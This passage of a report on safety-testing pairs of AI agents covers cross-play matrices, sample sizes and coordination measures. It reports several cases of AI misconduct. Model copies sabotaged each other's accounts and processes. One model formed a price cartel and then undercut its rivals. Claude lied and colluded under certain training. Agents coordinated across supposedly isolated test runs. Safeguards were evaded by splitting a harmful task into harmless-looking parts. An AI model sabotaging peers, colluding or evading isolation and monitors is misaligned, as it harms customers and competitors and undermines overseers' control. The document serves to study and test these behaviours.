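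The reply mostly fails for the two shops. Everyone involved might foresee high prices, but a shop has no general duty to charge its customers a competitive price, and negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses. We know who runs each agent and who receives the money, but we can't point to a rule that either shop has broken. Britain's market investigations offer one way around this, because the CMA can order sellers to change how they price without first finding anyone at fault.

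## How can a pair of agents be tested as a unit?

A company responsible for its agent needs to know how the agent will behave with other companies' agents. Most safety tests check whether a single model behaves well. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that this is the wrong scale when agents with different owners make deals with each other. A pair is harder to test than one agent, mainly because the result depends on which partner the tester picks.

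### From no partner to a stranger

The table lists five designs, from the least realistic to the most.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Lack of ability, and misconduct that needs no provocation | Anything that depends on a partner |
| A scripted partner | How the agent responds to one exact behaviour | How a live partner would respond in turn |
| Self-play | Feedback between two copies | Clashes between models with different habits |
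| Cross-play | Outcomes that depend on the combination of models | Partners outside the tested set |
| Partners the developer has never seen | Whether good behaviour carries over to strangers | Why it doesn't, when it doesn't |

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate the first three. In one, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%.

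The solo baseline shows that the models could weigh the evidence. It doesn't show whether agents kept their facts to themselves or shared them and were ignored. It also doesn't separate the harm done by discussion from the harm done by splitting up the facts. A test in which four agents each had all the facts before discussing the choice would separate the two.

Scripting one agent lets the experimenter control exactly how it behaves. Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But a scripted scout can't change its story when the listener grows suspicious, as a live agent might.

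In a self-play test, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None had information about the others at first. The copies sabotaged each other, for example by locking each other's accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed the other copies' processes. A test with one agent couldn't have found this behaviour. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled.

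Self-play has its own bias because copies tend to make the same choices. When 30 Claude agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Two copies may therefore agree or collide where two different models would not.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, show how much the choice of partner can matter. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Some players learned by trial and error from a huge number of games with copies of themselves. Others were programs that language models wrote and that then played without further help from the models. The table gives average scores in two-player games, out of a maximum of 25.

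| Player | With itself | With another run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Trial and error with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

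The two trial-and-error players did best in self-play, but both did worse than Claude's programs when paired with strangers. The player in the second row also did almost perfectly with players from other runs of its own method, so that kind of cross-play did not reveal this weakness either. Finding it would have required pairing the player with one made by a different method or with a different developer's model.

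The gap isn't always so large when language models play live. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports Hanabi scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. Mixed teams of two to five agents scored between the two, roughly as their self-play scores would suggest.

In a safety test, failure to coordinate with unfamiliar partners can be a good result. The Q-learning sellers, for example, lost most of their high prices when they met unfamiliar partners. A tester must therefore decide in advance which joint outcomes would be harmful.

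### A matrix for three models

A cross-play matrix records the outcome for every pairing of models. Three models give six pairings, three in self-play and three mixed. If the two sides have different roles, as when one state is always the aggressor, each mixed pairing has to be played both ways, which makes nine cells. Every cell should use the same scenarios, instructions and time limits, because changing any of these can alter the outcome as much as changing the partner.

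Suppose models A, B and C play a crisis game, and the table shows how often each combination ends in nuclear war. The numbers are invented.

| Aggressor | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| **B** | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| **C** | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Two Bs go to war in 70% of games, and the interaction effect for A and B is 70 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 40 points. A developer that tested B only against A would miss this and think B almost as peaceful as A. Replacing one A with C adds 40 points, and replacing the other adds 40 more, so the interaction effect for A and C is zero. C is aggressive with either partner, and a scripted partner would probably have exposed that. If the war rate for A and B had been 20% with A as the aggressor and 50% with B as the aggressor, the role would matter too, and a developer that played only one of the two versions would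 have missed it.

Real matrices contain similar patterns. *The Convention Gap* (2026) includes one for seven Hanabi bots, none of them language models. It covers all 49 ordered pairings, with 100 games in each. One bot, Flawed, often plays cards that may cost the team a life. The cards it played had an average estimated risk of failure between 36% and 39% with four of its partners, but 68% with a copy of itself. Four other bots never took a risk with any partner.

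Choosing the scenario takes as much care as choosing the partner. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents in both positions of a cooperative game and found that results depended on the partner and on the game's layout. A matrix of results from one scenario applies only to that scenario, even if it covers many games.

### Choosing among 55 pairings

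With m models there are m(m + 1)/2 pairings, so ten models give 55. If each of the ten models can have either of two prompts, there are 20 kinds of agent and 210 pairings, and with three prompts there are 465 pairings.

Some pairings can be tested more often than others. The ten self-play pairings are an obvious place to start, since many companies will run the same popular model. The most important mixed pairings are those likely to occur in practice and those where a failure would do the most damage.

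Another approach is to run each model with itself and with three others, which for ten models takes 25 pairings instead of 55, and then predict the rest by adding the two models' average effects. The predictions will be wrong wherever there is a large interaction effect, which is what the tester is looking for. The tester should therefore also run a random sample of the remaining pairings to see how far off the predictions are.

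A tester could also run a few games of every pairing, then run more games with the worst ones. The final estimate has to come from the new games alone. The worst pairings looked that bad partly by chance, so including the first games would exaggerate the problem.

### How many games are enough?

In Payne's nuclear tournament, 20 of 21 games reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The textbook margin of error for a percentage would put the true rate between 86% and 104%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula works better for small samples and extreme rates:

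[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of games and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 20/21 and n = 21, the interval runs from 77% to 99%.

Even this treats the 21 games as repeated trials of a single pairing, but they came from six. Each mixed pairing reached the threshold in all six of its games, which gives an interval of 61% to 100% for its rate of reaching it. The only game that stayed below the threshold was the single game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which gives that pairing an interval of 0% to 79%. The overall figure of 95% is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair, and the tournament can't show whether two copies of GPT-5.2 are safer than the other pairs.

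To compare two pairings with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games needed for each is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 50% and 80%, the formula gives 38.5, so each pairing needs 39 games. Telling 50% from 60% takes 388.

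Testing six pairings at 39 games each takes 234 games, and testing 55 pairings takes 2,145. Comparing all six with each other means 15 comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% then takes about 71 games per pairing. Estimating an interaction effect also takes more games, because the estimate combines the errors of four cells. With 39 games per cell and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points for a difference between two cells and 31 points for an interaction effect.

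Rare disasters are harder still. If a pair plays 39 games without one, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

### Why a long game isn't a large sample

Turns in the same game share a history, so, like the retaliations in the tit-for-tat feud, they aren't independent evidence. The sample size for Payne's tournament is therefore the number of games rather than the 329 turns.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating how similar turns from the same game are. If each game has k turns and the correlation between any two of them is w, the turns are worth about as much as

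(total turns) / [1 + (k − 1)w]

independent observations. Payne's games averaged 15.7 turns. If w were 0.5, the 329 turns would be worth about 39 observations. Longer games would barely help, because no game can be worth more than 1/w observations, which here is two.

A tester can still use data from every turn if the analysis accounts for which pair each turn came from. Wang and colleagues did this with 860 successful rounds of the reference game from 45 pairs of agents. They fitted a model that gave each pair its own starting level, so that one talkative pair didn't count as 19 separate results.

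### Measuring how two agents react to each other

The interaction effect describes how a game ended. A simple way to describe how it unfolded is to measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's last move. This is the chance that the agent defects after its partner defects, minus the chance that it defects after its partner cooperates. Tit-for-tat scores 1, while an agent that always defects scores 0, even if the game looks hostile.

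This measure can mislead in live play, because both agents may become more hostile as a deadline approaches even if neither is reacting to the other. The tester can avoid this by replacing some of the partner's moves with randomly chosen ones.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, developed related measures for debates without a known right answer. In each round an agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). An agent counts as responsive when it moves closer to where the others stood in the previous round, and the agent it moved towards gets credit for influence. Another model rates the reasoning behind each move, so unsupported changes count for less. If agent a has a share pₐ of all the influence among A agents, then

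asymmetry = 1 − H(p)/log A, where H(p) = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

Suppose B moves towards A three times and A moves towards B once, with equally good reasons. A then has three quarters of the influence, and the asymmetry is 0.19, on a scale from 0 (equal influence) to 1 (only A has influence). Pitre and colleagues found that their measures matched human judgements of debates better than consensus or a model's overall score did. But an agent moving closer to its partner doesn't prove that the partner influenced it, since agents also change their answers when they revise alone.

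To test whether a pair can recover from an accident, the tester replaces one move with a hostile one and compares the result with replays that leave the move unchanged. Two Pavlov players recover from such a change, unlike two tit-for-tat players.

Scripted tests alone are enough to predict how some pairs will behave. Suppose agent A answers a hostile move with k_A times as much hostility, and agent B with k_B times as much. After both have replied once, the hostility is k_A × k_B times its original level. The table shows how it changes over three such exchanges.

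| Pair | k_A × k_B | Disturbance left after three exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Two mild agents (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.25 | 2% |
| One mild, one touchy (0.5 and 1.2) | 0.60 | 22% |
| Two touchy agents (1.2 and 1.2) | 1.44 | 299% |

The touchy agent is safe with a mild partner and dangerous with a copy of itself, like model B in the invented matrix. Testers can estimate k by playing each agent against scripts, so for ten agents, ten sets of scripted games would give a forecast for all 55 pairings. They could then run live games for the pairs whose k values have a product close to 1 or higher. The forecast assumes that agents respond in proportion to what their partners do, but some don't. GPT-4, for example, kept defecting after a single defection by its partner.

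### Riedl's test for coordination

Two agents can also coordinate in ways that don't show in any single reaction, for instance by taking complementary roles. Riedl's information-based test is designed to detect this. In the experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. Agents couldn't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to respond differently from each other to succeed.

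Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that added an instruction to think about what the others might do. The analysis has four main steps.

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each guess, and label the result high or low.
2. Take two agents and measure how well their current states predict the next states of both. This information has four parts: what only the first agent provides, what only the second provides, what either provides (redundancy), and what only the two together provide (synergy).
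3. Repeat this for all 45 pairs in the group and take the median synergy.
4. Shuffle the data many times, recalculate, and subtract the typical shuffled value.

As a simple example of synergy, suppose the sum of two agents' guesses is on target only when one guesses high and the other low. We learn nothing from one guess about whether the total is right, but we can tell from both.

The shuffles are necessary because short records produce apparent synergy by chance. Riedl used two kinds. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which leaves the total unchanged but destroys any stable roles. The other changes the timing, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, it keeps each agent's own pattern while breaking the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which would preserve their alignment within each block. The main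 text's version is the better control for a pair because it removes coordination and leaves each agent's habits intact.

A second test asks whether the group's total error V predicts its own next value better than the individual agents X₁ to Xₙ do:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where I is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. A positive S suggests that something about the group as a whole matters, although redundancy between agents can push S below zero even when there is synergy.

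About 32% of groups showed significant synergy between pairs, far more than the 5% expected by chance. Only 3.5% of groups had a significant result on the second test, where the evidence for an effect comes from pooling all 600. The second test is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether a particular group is coordinating.

The choice of control can also reverse the result. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for steady trends, only the groups with the plain and persona prompts showed synergy. Riedl then corrected instead for the behaviour of simple programs that follow the feedback without coordinating, and only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. Riedl regards this correction as stricter, because agents that merely follow the same feedback can look coordinated.

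The three prompts led to similar success rates. Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted success on its own.

Applying the method to a pair requires long games. Two agents with two states each have four combined states and therefore 16 possible transitions, but a ten-round game provides only nine observed transitions. The 300-round pricing markets would be long enough, but the tester would have to pool many games of a 16-turn nuclear crisis.

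### What developers and institutes do now

Developers mostly test one model at a time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's most comprehensive alignment test as an automated audit of Claude's behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before its release. The agentic safety tests that Anthropic summarised for Claude Opus 5 covered malicious use, influence operations and resistance to hidden instructions.

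*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reviewed the gap for the Cooperative AI Foundation and found only two exceptions in system cards: some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the Opus 5 card, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending machines. That count leaves out the conversations between two copies of Claude in earlier cards. A blog post titled *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) also describes a search test in which Opus directed other Claude models, but the test measured how well the team performed, not whether its members led each other astray.

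Vending-Bench Arena, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, comes closest to cross-play between rivals. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which the models could email each other under human names. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus. The account shows that a model in a mixed market can agree on a minimum price with its rivals and then undercut them. But it covers only one market and has no comparison, so we can't tell whether Sol would have cheated any partner or only these.

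*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's largest published team, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The run was a demonstration and did not test how agents influence each other. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed the team's actions. Checks on separate commands can miss a harmful task that agents have divided into harmless-looking parts. According to Anderson, a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards this way in 2025.

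Anderson reports that during UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity tests, which were not meant to study interaction, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Besides being a safety finding, this is a statistical problem, because the formulas above assume that runs are independent, and they are not if agents can reach each other across runs.

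The most realistic setting is the AI Village, where 27 agents work on shared goals for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes it as a field site, not a controlled experiment. Researchers can find behaviour there that nobody thought to test for, but without a baseline they can't explain it.

None of these efforts tests the same agent in the same scenario alone, with a copy of itself, and with another developer's model, over enough games to compare the three. Anthropic's experiments had baselines and large samples but used only Claude models, while Vending-Bench Arena included rival models but had no such baselines.

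### Access, updates and realistic partners

Rivals' models are fairly easy to access once they are released. Chirra and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce their experiments with subscriptions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, at about $200 a month each, plus about $80 for two Chinese models. But outsiders can't buy access to unreleased models, or to the private prompts, tools and notes that turn a model into a company's pricing agent. A neutral laboratory could run agents that companies submit in sealed form and publish only the results. Competitors would then avoid showing each other their pricing agents, which could itself count as illegal contact.

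Test results go out of date with every new model. Replacing one of ten models means retesting ten of the 55 pairings, because the new model has to play itself and each of the other nine. If developers replaced each model twice a year, testers would have to repeat 200 pairings a year, or 7,800 games at 39 games per pairing, for a single scenario. Testers can't assume that an old version's results apply to the new one. Anderson notes that Claude lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic introduced certain business training, and stopped when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. The sabotage in Anthropic's rewriting experiment also varied greatly between versions of Claude.

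The hardest problem is knowing whether a test partner resembles a real one. Researchers often vary training to produce a diverse set of unfamiliar partners, but Chirra and colleagues point out that variety doesn't make such a set representative. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from simulated partners hold with people. It describes a plan to check this with 100 participants, who will each play alone and with four types of agent.

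A similar check is possible for pairs of language model agents. Companies could record how their agents' real counterparts behave, and testers could compare that behavior with that of the simulated partners. For example, if deployed rivals match price cuts far more often than simulated ones do, the simulated market is the wrong test, and adding more games would not fix it.
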